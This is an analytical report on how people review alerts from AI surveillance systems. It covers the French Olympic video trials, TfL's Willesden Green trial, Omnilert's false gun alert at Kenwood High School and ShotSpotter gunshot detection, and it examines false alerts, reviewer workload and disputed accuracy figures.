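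The ban on relying on an alert alone is easy to satisfy. When the software reported someone in a closed railway tunnel, the reviewer checked the live pictures, saw the person and called security staff. The official record of the offence names the reviewer but does not mention the software. That is defensible because the pictures showed the offence itself, not just a resemblance to a suspect. But a defendant reading the record would not learn why the reviewer was watching that camera.

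### Results by type of event

The law also required an evaluation. The committee that wrote it, chaired by Christian Vigouroux, included members of parliament, independent experts and representatives of the organisations using the software. The Comité d'évaluation's *Expérimentation de traitements algorithmiques d'images légalement collectées* (2025) covers use by the Paris police, the national railway SNCF, the Paris transport operator RATP and the town of Cannes. At its largest, the trial involved about 800 cameras in some 70 places.

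| User and period | Type of event | Alerts | False | Relevant, according to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, Olympics | Person in a closed area | 1,546 | 21% | 11 |
| RATP, Olympics | Too many people | 346 | 12% | 1 |
| RATP, Olympics | Abandoned object | 193 | 78% | 2 |
| SNCF, Olympics | Abandoned object | 270 | 62% | 21 |
| SNCF, six events | Person in a closed area | 893 | 26% | No separate count |
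| Paris police, Paralympics | Too many people | 401 | 10% | No separate count |

The committee was broadly satisfied with the detection of dense crowds, wrong-way movement and people in closed areas. Perspective often caused the mistakes about closed areas. A passenger on a platform can appear to be on the track because the camera's flat image shows their head and chest in front of the rails. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the Olympic rowing venue east of Paris, branches, animals and insects also set off alerts.

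Abandoned objects were much harder to detect. Of SNCF's 168 false alerts about them during the Olympics, station furniture caused 94, and puddles, reflections and other effects of light or surroundings caused 35. The software sometimes mistook people sitting still, particularly homeless people, for objects. It did worst with fires and falls. It mistook car lights and illuminated signs for fires, and in Cannes it mistook a kerb for a person on the ground.

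Some of the favourable figures may be unreliable. The committee reports that more than 80% of SNCF's 989 alerts during the Olympics were correct. That would require at least 685 correct alerts about closed areas, but SNCF counted only 660 over all six events.

A low number of false alerts can also mean that staff set the threshold so high that the software hardly ever raised any alert. RATP configured the software to report only very fast crowd movements and got no such alerts during the Olympics.

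The users rarely measured how often the software missed something, although the committee repeatedly asked them to check samples of video. At Vaires-sur-Marne, the software detected two police patrols in the monitored area, and the police later confirmed, at the committee's request, that no other patrol had been there that day. In Cannes, the software failed to detect some of the guns police officers carried during the film festival. After staff chose lower cameras and improved the settings, it detected soldiers' weapons at the Christmas market.

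### When is a bag abandoned?

Whether two faces belong to the same person is a factual question for a reviewer, but whether an object has been abandoned is less clear. If a suitcase stands alone for a minute while its owner waits just outside the camera's view, nobody has abandoned it, but software that flags it may be working exactly as configured. The committee thought such an alert could count as correct, since it prompts a person to check.

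SNCF needed a more practical rule, so its staff treated objects as irrelevant if they had no contents or their contents were visible, such as brooms and buckets. They considered closed bags, opaque bin liners and gas cylinders worth checking. Of the 270 alerts during the Olympics, 102 were about real unattended objects, a precision of 38%. But 81 of those objects were cleaning equipment, which left 21 relevant alerts, or 8% of the total.

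Two reviewers could therefore disagree about 81 of the 270 alerts without either making a mistake, if one asked whether the object was unattended and the other asked whether it might be dangerous. The rate at which reviewers accept false alerts means little until they agree on which question to answer. Adding a second reviewer does not help, because the disagreement is about the definition rather than what the camera shows.

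Crowding alerts have a similar problem, because software can estimate the number of people per square metre, but whether that number is too high depends on the place and the time. Five people per square metre might be normal on a platform after a concert but dangerous on a staircase. RATP counted 305 correct crowding alerts during the Olympics and considered only one of them relevant.

Even a category that sounds precise, such as "a person in a closed area", covers both trespassers and maintenance workers. The reviewer has to know who is allowed to be there, and the picture may not show that.

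The alerts also did not mark the part of the picture that had triggered them. RATP would have liked a marker. SNCF preferred its staff to examine the picture without being influenced by the software, though staff sometimes struggled to find what had triggered an alert. A marker would save time, but it could draw attention away from the rest of the scene, just as soldiers watching an argument on CCTV overlooked a suspicious parcel.

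### Willesden Green

Transport for London (TfL), the city's transport authority, gave its reviewers better options. At Willesden Green, an Underground station in north-west London, a supervisor could mark an alert as invalid, valid with action required, or valid with no action required. The last option would cover a correct alert about a cleaner's bucket.

TfL's *Smart Stations Willesden Green Station End of PoC Review* describes the trial, which ran from October 2022 to September 2023 and used the station's roughly 20-year-old analogue cameras.

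| What the software reported | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Fare evasion | Over 26,000 |
| Entry to a closed area | Slightly over 7,000 |
| Standing over the yellow line for more than 30 seconds | 2,194 |
| Sitting on a bench for more than 10 minutes | 1,953 |
| Unfolded bicycles and e-scooters | 644 |
| Passengers stuck at the gates or stairs | 127 |
| Unattended items | 76 |
| Raised arms | 66 |
| Wheelchairs | 59 |
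| Weapons | 6 |

These numbers include staged tests. A police officer carried a machete and a handgun around the station to test the software. Nobody reported anyone else carrying a weapon there during the trial.

Several types of alert did not match what staff wanted to know. TfL had hoped to detect aggression but could not, so it detected raised arms instead, a gesture staff could also use to call for help. The software could not tell an e-scooter from a child's scooter, and TfL switched off the scooter alert. Litter alerts were very accurate, but TfL dropped them because staff found them annoying. At one platform gate, the software kept correctly reporting train drivers who were checking that their trains were empty, so TfL stopped monitoring that gate.

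The software raised more than 44,000 alerts. Just over 19,000, about 55 a day, went to supervisors in real time, and the system acknowledged the other 25,000 automatically. Most of the alerts were about fare evasion, and TfL had agreed with the unions not to send those to station staff because confronting fare dodgers could lead to violence.

Supervisors did not have to use the system. Twenty-five supervisors and managers used it, but they acknowledged fewer alerts towards the end. TfL says staff acknowledged more than 60% of alerts overall. They acknowledged 36% of the safeguarding alerts, which covered behaviour such as standing over the yellow line and included time limits based on past suicide attempts.

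Some supervisors acknowledged alerts hours or days late, which raised the average response time. TfL then had the system automatically acknowledge any alert that nobody had answered within an hour. This lowered the average without making anyone respond sooner. An acknowledgement in the log therefore does not prove that a person looked at the alert.

However, staff could act on an alert without acknowledging it. TfL noticed a large increase in announcements asking passengers to step back from the yellow line, so the 36% figure may understate the software's effect on what staff did.

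### How many minutes an alert takes

A simple check might take a minute, but it could easily take three if the reviewer has to look through other cameras for a bag's owner. The table applies both times to the two trials. It assumes three shifts a day, except at Willesden Green, where it assumes two because the night staff had TfL turn off all alerts except those about people on the track.

| Trial | Alerts per day | Alerts per shift | Time per shift at 1 minute each | Time per shift at 3 minutes each |
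|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNCF, 56 days | 28 | 9 | 9 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Willesden Green | 55 | 28 | 28 minutes | 1 hour 23 minutes |
| RATP, Olympics | 104 | 35 | 35 minutes | 1 hour 44 minutes |
| Cannes Film Festival | 2,861 | 954 | 16 hours | 48 hours |

SNCF's existing staff could handle the alerts. At Willesden Green, even the shorter time adds noticeably to a supervisor's workload, and alerts can arrive at inconvenient times.

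In Cannes, the software produced more alerts than the one police officer on duty could check. It generated 37,194 from 17 cameras in 13 days, about one every 30 seconds around the clock. Officers dealt with 25,639, which left them at most about 44 seconds for each, even without breaks. They did not get to the other 11,555, so if one of those was about a real emergency, the alert did not help. None of the alerts they checked required anyone to go to the scene.

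Police officers in Cannes called the first version of the software discouraging, which fits the laboratory finding that people stop responding to alarms that are usually false. The officers became much more positive after Cannes raised the threshold for its later events.

RATP's workload was manageable, but only 14 of its 2,085 alerts during the Olympics were relevant, or one in 149. At 35 alerts a shift, a reviewer would see a relevant one about once every four shifts, and people tend to miss targets that rare. At one minute per check, RATP's staff would have spent about two and a half hours checking alerts for each relevant one.

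### What the alerts led to

SNCF sent staff to the scene seven times because of the software. Six of these were for people in closed areas and one was for an abandoned object. RATP's reviewers passed 62 cases to its security control room. RATP describes all 62 as interventions, but according to the Comité d'évaluation, only some of them led to an intervention.

The Paris police say 55 of their 431 alerts during the Paralympics led the command room to act. The committee counted only one police intervention, at Vaires-sur-Marne, that depended on the software. In Cannes, officers went to check a reported weapon at the Christmas market and found a blunt katana that someone had won at a fairground stall.

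These numbers are low partly because Paris had an extraordinary number of police officers, soldiers, security guards and volunteers on duty during the Games. They were likely to notice a dangerous crowd before a reviewer called them. The software was more useful at Vaires-sur-Marne, where it monitored a large uninhabited area without permanent patrols and police could use drones to check alerts.

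### The operators' case

SNCF has about 70,000 cameras and only a few dozen people to watch them. Without software, staff mostly use the cameras to check on incidents that somebody else has reported. SNCF also has to cordon off about 14,000 unattended objects a year. If an alert comes early enough, staff may find the owner still in the station and avoid stopping the trains.

SNCF's best example of an intervention involved a man on the Eurostar tracks at the Gare du Nord who was willing to crawl under a locomotive. An accident could have killed him and disrupted trains between Paris and London for hours. The software cost SNCF about €238,000, or €34,000 for each of its seven interventions, not counting staff time. Preventing even one death would make that good value, though it seems a lot to spend on moving trespassers on.

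Most of the staff who worked with the software wanted to keep it, including five of the six SNCF reviewers who answered a survey. One SNCF reviewer said the false alerts didn't bother him because he always understood what had caused them. But a police officer told the committee that the software was perhaps the future, but not the present.

Several users also found the law too narrow. During the Olympics, a marten damaged fibre-optic cables three nights running. The Paris police, who did not yet know the cause, considered using the software to find when something approached the cables, but decided that the law probably did not allow it. Staff identified the marten by watching the video themselves.

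### Objections

France's data protection authority, the CNIL, argued in 2022 that only a specific law could authorise cameras that flag behaviour, because automatic detection changes the nature of surveillance as well as its extent. When the government proposed such a law, the CNIL warned that even a trial would be a turning point, because it would help define the role of artificial intelligence in public surveillance.

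The digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2023) told parliament that nobody could show the software was necessary for the Games, and called for a ban. It later told the committee that the Games were a pretext for introducing the technology, and that analysing people's bodies and outlines could count as processing biometric data. The committee disagreed with the claim about biometric data because the software did not identify individuals. It found no breach of civil liberties in the trial, but called for close supervision to prevent misuse.

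La Quadrature du Net's other main fear is that modest systems prepare the way for facial recognition, and the trials give this some support. TfL first promised to blur all faces, then stopped blurring those of suspected fare dodgers so that it could identify repeat offenders. French staff said they would like software that could follow individuals, spot street vendors or search for a car by its colour.

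CNCDH's *Surveillance de l'espace public* (2024), an opinion from France's national human rights commission, warned that automation bias would lead reviewers to follow the software's instructions instead of checking them. There is little sign of this in the results. RATP's reviewers considered fewer than 1% of the Olympic alerts relevant, and many alerts at Willesden Green went unanswered. Reviewers might also stop looking for incidents that the software does not report, but the French trial had too little data on missed incidents to show whether they did.

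### After the trial

The committee let politicians decide whether to continue. The Sénat, the upper house of parliament, found the results too limited to justify making the scheme permanent or abandoning it, and saw several reasons to extend the trial.

The original authorisation ended on 31 March 2025. A report from the lower house, the Assemblée nationale, describes a bill to allow similar software in shops as following on from what was done for the 2024 and 2030 Games. This suggests parliament has renewed the scheme in some form for the 2030 Winter Olympics in the French Alps. The lower house's committee approved the bill with changes.

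London has also continued testing, with a narrower task. A later trial at Custom House station in east London uses software to detect people and objects on the track and ignore passing trains, according to Enfield Dispatch's *TfL considers using ai to improve passenger safety on platforms*.

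## The gun alert at Kenwood High School

Hundreds of American schools use software that scans camera footage for guns. Like the systems tested in Paris and London, it flags objects without identifying people, but its alerts can bring armed police. On 20 October 2025, officers in Baltimore County, Maryland, pointed guns at a 16-year-old and handcuffed him after the software flagged his bag of Doritos as a gun. School safety staff had cancelled the alert about 17 minutes before the first officer arrived.

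### Two reviews and fifteen recipients

Omnilert, a company in Virginia, makes the software. Baltimore County's school district introduced it in 2023 and had connected all 165 schools by spring 2024. As Matthews (2026) explains in *What is Omnilalert?*, Omnilert's own staff check every detection that scores above a threshold and forward those that may show a gun. The district's safety staff then check each forwarded alert and either cancel it or accept it and notify the police.

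Other people also receive the forwarded alert, without waiting for the second check. The district says it sends alerts to principals and other staff only "for awareness purposes". According to The Baltimore Banner, Maryland's inspector general for education found that 15 people received the Kenwood alert, five from the school system and ten from the police department.

### From 7:04 to 7:23

The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025), a joint statement with the police.

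| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issued the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two senior district safety staff and the police department's school safety facilitator reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reported the alert to the school resource officer, a police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours |
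| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrived, responding to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon" |

The principal, Kate Smith, had opened a link in a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the picture. The district sent the cancellation as another text message, and the inspector general found that someone zooming in on a phone could easily overlook it. Smith told investigators that she had tried to contact the safety staff, and that she noticed the cancellation only after police told her they had cleared the grounds.

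Taki Allen and three friends, all of them Black, were waiting for a ride home from football practice. Simpson (2026), in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun*, recounts what happened next, as alleged in a lawsuit the four later filed. At least six police cars pulled up, and eight officers ran towards them, several with guns drawn. The officers made all four kneel, handcuffed them and searched them. "It's the Omnilert," one officer said when they found no weapon. Another thanked the boys for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem".

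### How a cancelled alert reached the police

The second reviewers correctly cancelled the alert within about two minutes. Cancelling it let people know that it was false, but did not prevent anyone who already had the picture from passing it on.

According to the summary of the lawsuit on the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Omnilert* page, Smith sent the resource officer a screenshot. A screenshot stays the same when somebody cancels the alert, so the officer could not tell from it that the alert was more than ten minutes out of date. Either the officer or the precinct could have checked with the safety staff.

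The police department also had the information it needed to stop the response, because its own school safety facilitator had helped cancel the alert. But the officers who went to the school did not know about the reviewers' decision. This differs from the early London face recognition trials, where officers on the street sometimes overruled the reviewers.

Sending alerts to more people creates more chances for this mistake. The district has sent staff thousands of alerts since 2023. Suppose it sent 2,000, reviewers cancelled nearly all of them, and each of 15 recipients mistakenly reported one in every 10,000 cancelled alerts to the police. The district should then expect about three unnecessary armed responses, compared with about one if each alert went to five people.

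Principals also get little practice. If there were 2,000 alerts across 165 schools in two years, a typical principal would have seen about 12, while the central safety staff would have handled nearly three a day. Someone who sees an apparent gun every two months is more likely to be alarmed by it and less likely to remember how the district announces a cancellation.

Charles County, another Maryland district that uses Omnilert, sends alerts only to its security team. Jason Stoddard, the district's safety director, told The Baltimore Banner that "principals are not security experts" (Griffin, 2025). His team reviews each alert before involving the police, and can send the principal a picture to identify the student. Often the team then only has to call the parents about a toy.

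### The reviewers who forwarded the alert

The first review at Kenwood failed. Omnilert's staff looked at the image, thought it showed a gun and forwarded it within seconds. Omnilert spokesperson Blake Mitchell blamed the lighting, the colour of the bag and the way Allen held it. He said most people would still think it looked like a gun, even knowing it wasn't one. Allen disagreed. Police had shown him the picture, and he said it "looked like a bag of chips." Omnilert has not published the image, citing its privacy policy.

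According to the inspector general, the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, which held something that stuck out a little beyond his fingers, rather than to the bag alone. That may help engineers fix the fault, but under either explanation the reviewers had to decide whether a small object in a teenager's hand was a gun.

Omnilert's reviewers remove most of the software's mistakes. The inspector general found that the reviewers filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Fewer than 1% of the alerts they forwarded to the district between November 2023 and November 2025 required anyone to notify the police.

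Suppose the software flags 100,000 objects, 40 of which require the police, and the company's staff forward 4,000. If those include all 40, review raises the share that need police from one in 2,500 to one in 100. The staff have accepted only about 4% of the alerts that did not need police, compared with 25% of mismatched faces in Howard's experiment. But many of the objects were probably easy to reject, and the 40 in this example would be the most the inspector general's figures allow.

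Even after a 25-fold improvement, about 99 of every 100 forwarded alerts do not need police. A company reviewer is right to forward a doubtful image, because people could die if a real gun is missed. But forwarding doubtful images makes sense only if someone else looks at them before the police act.

The lawsuit alleges that the software put the probability of a gun at 90%. If most forwarded alerts carried similar figures, the figures were badly wrong, because accurate ones would mean that about nine in ten of those alerts showed guns. A principal who saw "90%" would have good reason to hurry. It would have been more useful to tell the principal that fewer than one in 100 of these alerts needs police.

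In November 2025, police also responded to a report of a possible gun at Parkville High School, in the same county, and found no threat, according to Patch's *Students Relocated After AI Reports Possible Gun At Parkville High* (2025). Under the district's procedure, police should respond only after its safety staff accept an alert. If staff followed the procedure that day, both reviews let the alert through. Staff may still have been right to ask police to look, since an object can be suspicious enough to check without being a gun.

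### Sending an alert at once or holding it for review

The best reason to send alerts to everyone immediately is that shootings can be very short. At Antioch High School in Nashville in January 2025, a 17-year-old fired ten rounds in about 17 seconds, according to the Campus Alert Archive. He killed one student and then himself. A two-minute review that began with the first shot would have ended about 100 seconds after the shooting stopped.

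Police could not have arrived within 17 seconds either. At Kenwood, they arrived six minutes after the principal's report. If the drive took six minutes, a two-minute review would delay their arrival from six minutes after the alert to eight. The review would therefore keep them from preventing the first shot only if the camera had spotted the gun six to eight minutes before that shot. In a longer attack, though, a two-minute delay could lead to several more deaths.

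People inside the building can act faster, by locking doors or moving students away from a corridor, so they gain the most from an immediate alert. But frequent lockdowns disrupt the school. If a typical school received 12 alerts in two years and locked down for each, its students would go through six lockdowns a year, almost all of them unnecessary.

A district can set different rules for different responses. It could tell building staff at once that an image is under review, so that they can take precautions, but allow only the safety staff to call the police. Or it could send officers towards the school immediately and have them wait nearby for the result. At Kenwood, officers who set off at 7:04 would have been about two minutes into the drive when the reviewers cancelled the alert. Sending officers early would save time in a real attack, but any cancellation would have to reach their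 cars reliably.

Holding every alert for the district's review would create a different risk, because staff may not be available to review it. Three people reviewed the Kenwood alert within two minutes on a Monday evening. A district that depends on its safety staff also needs someone on duty at night and a rule for what happens when nobody answers.

### Who was at fault

Omnilert expressed regret but said "the process functioned as intended", according to ABC7's *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun* (2025). This fairly describes the company's part if its reviewers are supposed to forward anything that might be a gun, but not the whole process, which ended with police searching boys whom the reviewers had already cleared.

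The school district gave two accounts of the principal's role. Two days after the incident, Griffin reported that Smith had followed protocol by alerting the resource officer. The following week, the district said in a statement that principals receive alerts for information only, and that it would make sure staff understood and followed the established procedures. The district told investigators that it had trained principals in person before switching the system on, but it provided no attendance logs, so the investigators could not verify this.

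Baltimore County Police said officers "responded appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided ...". The report of "a suspicious person with a weapon" would have sounded much more reliable than an unconfirmed software alert. Officers expecting an armed person will approach with more force, so the missing information affected both whether they came and how they treated the boys.

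Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, rejected that explanation. He told Griffin that nothing justified pointing eight guns at an unarmed teenager. Davis also believes race played a part in both the software and the decision to call the police, and he questioned whether the principal would have reported white students. Allen went into therapy and now avoids the benches where the police found him.

The inspector general found no evidence that the software was biased, reasoning that it looks at moving objects and does not consider race or gender. That is incomplete because software can ignore race and still make more mistakes about one group, for example if a dark object is harder to recognise against darker skin. The Court of Appeal criticised South Wales Police for not checking their face recognition software for this kind of difference. For gun detection, investigators would need to compare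 false alerts across groups of students, allowing for how often each group appears on camera, but even this comparison would not answer Davis's question about the principal.

### What has changed since

The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, and that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages so everyone sees an alert in the same format. According to WMAR-2 News' *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, the findings also include a warning that the district loses control of an alert once police are involved. Training for executives and police should take place twice a year.

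The district said it would adopt the recommendations. It retrained all administrators in November 2025 and told them to take any concerns directly to senior staff. The police joined the retraining and reminded school resource officers what to do after hours. The training should help people who remember it, but a principal who believes a student has a gun may forget a procedure she last practised months ago. Sending the alert to fewer people, or making its status impossible to miss, would depend less on memory.

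Allen and his friends sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. They allege that school officials "unleashed this technology on their own students" without protocols to protect against false alerts, as Griffith (2026) reports in *Students sue Baltimore County schools*. They want damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using gun detection until they have adequate procedures for verifying alerts, communicating cancellations and training staff.

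The Lawyers' Committee, which represents them, wants every cancellation to appear automatically in the police dispatch system. It also wants dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending officers, and to tell the officers that the call began with an AI alert. At 7:17 the Kenwood alert had been cancelled for 11 minutes, so this check could have stopped the response even though the principal had missed the message. The check would work only if the caller mentioned the alert, because a dispatcher who hears only about a person with a weapon has no reason to look for an alert.

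### Guns found and guns missed

The inspector general found that fewer than 1% of the district's alerts required police. The lawsuit cites this finding but overstates it, claiming that more than 99% of the alerts were false. Some of the alerts that didn't require police involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. If a student brings a realistic toy gun to school and the software flags it, the software has worked as designed, and staff may want to know, but nobody needs to send armed officers.

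The same ambiguity affects claims of success. Stoddard said that there had been no false positives in Charles County, but he also described alerts about students playing with toy weapons. His claim is easier to believe if he counts those alerts as correct.

There is little published evidence of these systems detecting real guns. Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, reports that a system in one district identified six real firearms. Judging that result would require knowing how many false alerts the district received and whether staff would have found the guns anyway. Julian Jones, a Baltimore County councilman, said officials had shown him cases in which Omnilert helped prevent bad outcomes, but the joint statement gives no details.

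Even less is known about misses. A student injured at Antioch sued Omnilert in May 2026, alleging that its software was running but did not detect the gunman's handgun before he fired. The student also alleges that the company did not adequately disclose how camera placement, distance, lighting and the weapon's visibility limit detection. Nobody has proved these allegations in court. A school could measure some of those limits itself by having a police officer carry an unloaded handgun past its cameras when the building is empty, much as an officer did for TfL at Willesden Green.

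## Gunshot microphones and the staff who screen their alerts

ShotSpotter uses microphones on lamp posts and similar structures to pick up bangs and tell police where they came from. More than 140 American cities had it by 2023. Its alerts are screened by reviewers who work for SoundThinking, the company that makes and sells the system. When they accept a sound as gunfire, police normally go straight to the scene, whereas Omnilert's reviewers sent the picture from Kenwood High School to district staff for a second check.

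### From a bang to an alert

At least three microphones must pick up a sharp, sudden sound before the system sends a recording for review, according to SoundThinking's *Overview of Community Privacy Protections* (2026). The software locates the source by comparing when the sound reached each microphone, a method called multilateration. Sound travels about 340 metres a second, so if one microphone picks up the sound a second before another, the source is about 340 metres closer to the first. That places the source somewhere along a curve on the map. A third microphone adds a second curve, and the source should be where the two cross. Buildings can cause errors by reflecting the sound and delaying its arrival.

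Company staff tested the method with live gunfire in Pittsburgh. *Precision and accuracy of acoustic gunshot location in an urban environment* (Calhoun, Dunson and colleagues, 2021) reports that the system could locate 96% of shots to within 15 metres when six or more microphones contributed. The test did not measure how often the system mistakes other noises for gunfire.

The software also classifies the sound, for instance as a gunshot, a firecracker or a helicopter. A reviewer then listens to a short clip, which includes one second before and after the sound under the NYPD's 2026 policy. The reviewer also sees the waveform, the number of microphones that picked up the sound and the direction it came from. The company aims to alert police within 60 seconds, and in New York in June 2023 it took an average of 43 seconds.

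The Associated Press' *Confidential document reveals key human role in gunshot tech* (2023) reports that reviewers are instructed to consider whether the sound has the rhythm of gunfire, whether the waveform looks like "a sideways Christmas tree", and whether they feel completely certain. Compelling audio can outweigh everything else. Robert Maher, an expert on gunshot acoustics who read the document, said some recordings are obvious, but with others "you can convince yourself it is a gunshot".

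In June 2022, the company stopped showing reviewers the software's confidence score. Hiding the score should make their judgement more independent, as it may for face matches. They apparently still know how the software classified the sound, since their job is to confirm or change that classification.

### How often reviewers overrule the software

SoundThinking said in 2021 that its reviewers agreed with the software more than 90% of the time. But according to a letter cited in Max (2023), *SoundThinking's Black-Box Gunshot Detection Method*, reviewers rejected 648,332 of 691,392 sounds from Chicago, or 94%, over 11 months of that year. Brendan Max heads the forensic science division of the public defender's office in Cook County, which includes Chicago. He takes the letter to mean that reviewers overturned 94% of the software's gunshot classifications, and he argues that either the software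 or the reviewers must be making many mistakes.

Both figures could be right if the software had already classified many of the 691,392 sounds as something other than gunfire, because a reviewer who dismisses one of those sounds is agreeing with the software. If reviewers disagreed with the software about at most 10% of the Chicago sounds, they overturned no more than 69,000 gunshot classifications and accepted about 43,000. They would then have rejected at most 62% of the software's gunshot classifications, and possibly far fewer.

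On either reading, the reviewers have to dismiss so many harmless noises that even a low error rate can produce many false alerts. Suppose that 660,000 of the Chicago sounds were harmless and the reviewers wrongly accepted 2% of them. That would be 13,200 false alerts, or 31% of the 43,060 alerts that went to police. The reviewers also had to work quickly, because Chicago alone produced a sound every 42 seconds on average.

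### Changing the classification

In 2020, the software classified a noise in Chicago as a firecracker with 98% confidence, and a reviewer quickly relabelled it as a gunshot. Prosecutors used the recording to help charge Michael Williams with murdering a man in his car. The company had also placed the sound at two locations more than a mile apart. The second was nearer to where the shooting had allegedly happened, according to *Shots in the Dark*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

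When Williams's lawyers asked the judge to examine the scientific value of the ShotSpotter evidence, prosecutors stopped relying on it. A judge then dismissed the case for lack of evidence, after Williams had spent nearly a year in jail.

Overruling the software may have been correct. Even if its 98% figure was accurate, one in 50 such noises would not be a firecracker, and reviewers are there to catch those. But the relabelling alone doesn't show whether this noise was one of them.

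In two other cases, analysts changed the record after hearing from police. *Shots in the Dark* describes a 2018 incident in Chicago in which federal agents fired at a man and the system recorded only two shots. An analyst found five more, presumably the man's, after police asked the company to look again. In a 2016 case in New York State, an analyst changed a sound's label from "helicopter" to gunshots after police got in touch. A judge later threw out the conviction of a man accused of shooting at officers, calling the ShotSpotter evidence unreliable.

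The extra shots may well have been on the recordings. But an analyst who knows what police think happened is in a much worse position to judge an ambiguous noise than the original reviewer, who knows only the sound. People in the simulated face searches were also more likely to pick a man whose biography listed similar crimes. The company could send the second analyst a batch of clips without revealing which one police had asked about, or why.

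### What police found in Chicago and New York

The Chicago Office of Inspector General's *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021) covers 50,176 alerts that police responded to between January 2020 and May 2021. Police found evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases, which is 9.1% of all alerts, or 10.9% of the 41,830 with a recorded outcome. The higher figure is probably fairer, because many of the 8,346 alerts without an outcome may be duplicates. The inspector general kept almost the same number of alerts (8,379) that were tagged as duplicates.

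Police stops directly linked to 1,056 of the alerts involved 1,740 people, and officers recovered at least one gun after 152 of those alerts. Some officers also cited the frequency of alerts in an area as a reason to stop someone or pat them down, so an unconfirmed alert can count against people who walk down the same street weeks later.

New York's results were similar. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Police Department's Oversight* (2024) found that police confirmed between 8% and 20% of alerts as shootings in the months it sampled. In June 2023, police responded to 940 alerts. They confirmed 122 (13%), judged 47 (5%) unfounded because the noise was something else, such as a firecracker, and could not determine whether the other 771 (82%) were shootings. They spent about 427 hours investigating the unfounded and unconfirmed alerts, or twice that if two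 officers responded to each one.

Police arrived sooner after alerts than after emergency calls about outdoor gunfire, taking an average of 3 minutes 50 seconds instead of 5 minutes 28 seconds. Those times are counted from when police received the alert or call. The alert reaches police 43 seconds after the shot, but a caller also needs time to phone. If callers take a minute, the system saves almost two minutes. The benefit may be smaller in other cities. A University of Michigan summary (2026) cites research that found no meaningful effect on police response times in Detroit.

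The system also led police to shootings they might otherwise have missed, since nobody had called 911 about 33 of New York's 122 confirmed incidents. SoundThinking (2024) complained that the audit "measures the wrong thing" by ignoring whether the system alerts police to gunfire, helps them respond quickly and saves lives. Those measures are reasonable, but a city also has to know how many false alerts it is accepting in return.

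### Where the 97% comes from

SoundThinking says its system is 97% accurate. Edgeworth Economics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy, 2019-2022* (2023), which SoundThinking commissioned, calculated an accuracy of 97.63% for 2022 and a false alert rate of 0.36%, or roughly 970 of the 270,367 alerts that year.

The calculation counts an alert as correct unless a police department reports a possible error and SoundThinking investigates and agrees. According to a list Max obtained, Chicago's police and emergency dispatchers sent the company 27 notices in 2020 asking it to reclassify a sound. There were 34,167 alerts that year. Even if 10,000 of them had been false, the company would have heard about at most 27.

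An earlier edition, Edgeworth Analytics' *Independent Audit of the ShotSpotter Accuracy* (2022), tested the effect of under-reporting by some customers. It excluded those who reported the fewest errors, and accuracy fell by less than one percentage point. This shows that a few unusually silent customers do not distort the average, but it cannot show that a typical customer reports most of the errors. Matthews, Murray and Dean (2022), in a university report on the system, also concluded that the company's methods lacked reasonable scientific rigour.

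New York's records suggest that many errors go unreported. In June 2023, police judged 47 alerts, or 5% of the total, to be unfounded. Even if all 771 unconfirmed alerts were real shots, the error rate would be about 14 times the one Edgeworth reported for the previous year.

### No evidence of a shot, or no shot?

Police can easily fail to find evidence of real gunfire. The shooter may use a revolver, which does not eject casings, or may pick the casings up. The bullet may hit nobody, and witnesses may not want to talk. Based on the New York figures, precision could therefore be anywhere from 13%, if every unconfirmed alert was false, to 95%, if they were all gunshots.

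The answer depends on how often police find evidence when somebody really has fired a gun. If they never wrongly confirm a false alert,

precision = share of alerts confirmed ÷ share of real shootings for which police find evidence

| Police find evidence after | Precision in Chicago | Precision in New York, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 15% of real shootings | 73% | 87% |
| 25% | 44% | 52% |
| 50% | 22% | 26% |
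| 75% | 15% | 17% |

For 97% of alerts to be correct, police would have to find evidence after only about one in nine real shootings in Chicago and one in seven in New York. That is possible, but the three handguns most common in Chicago crimes all eject a casing with every shot, leaving evidence police could find. New York also counts a 911 call reporting a shooting as confirmation, but callers can also mistake fireworks for gunfire, so some confirmed alerts may be false.

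Edgeworth cites an estimate that 88% of gunfire goes unreported, which would help explain why so few alerts are confirmed. But that estimate comes from comparing ShotSpotter data in Washington with 911 calls, so it depends on the system's alerts being gunfire. If many were fireworks, the real share would be lower.

SoundThinking's *Why the Chicago OIG Report is Misunderstood* also argues that an alert is itself digital evidence that gunfire occurred. The recording is evidence, and someone else could listen to it. But the reviewer's decision to label the sound as gunfire cannot be used as evidence that the label was correct.

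### Tests that would settle it

The most direct test would be to fire real guns safely in ordinary neighbourhoods and set off firecrackers, nail guns and engine backfires in the same places, without telling the reviewers. According to Max, an independent test of a rival system, SECURES, in two Virginia cities included firecrackers for this reason. SoundThinking's Pittsburgh test took place in car parks and playing fields on a quiet night, with unusually many microphones. A new test would need to include tall buildings, traffic and different distances.

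Controlled firing would measure the acceptance rates for gunshots and for other bangs. To calculate precision, researchers would also need to know how common each kind of sound is in a particular city, which would be quite different on the Fourth of July because of fireworks.

They could estimate this by having independent experts classify a random sample of a city's recordings, including those the company rejected. The experts should not know the first decision or what police found. Because experts can also be wrong, the sample should include recordings from the controlled firing to show how far to trust them. Running the software alone on the same clips would show whether it does better with a reviewer than without one, a question that Geoffrey Morrison, a forensic voice specialist, raised with the Associated Press. In his study of voice identification, every human listener did worse than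 the software.

A cheaper check would be to scatter spent casings at some sites and send officers to search them as usual. If officers found casings at 60% of the sites, it would be hard to believe that they find evidence after only one real shooting in seven.

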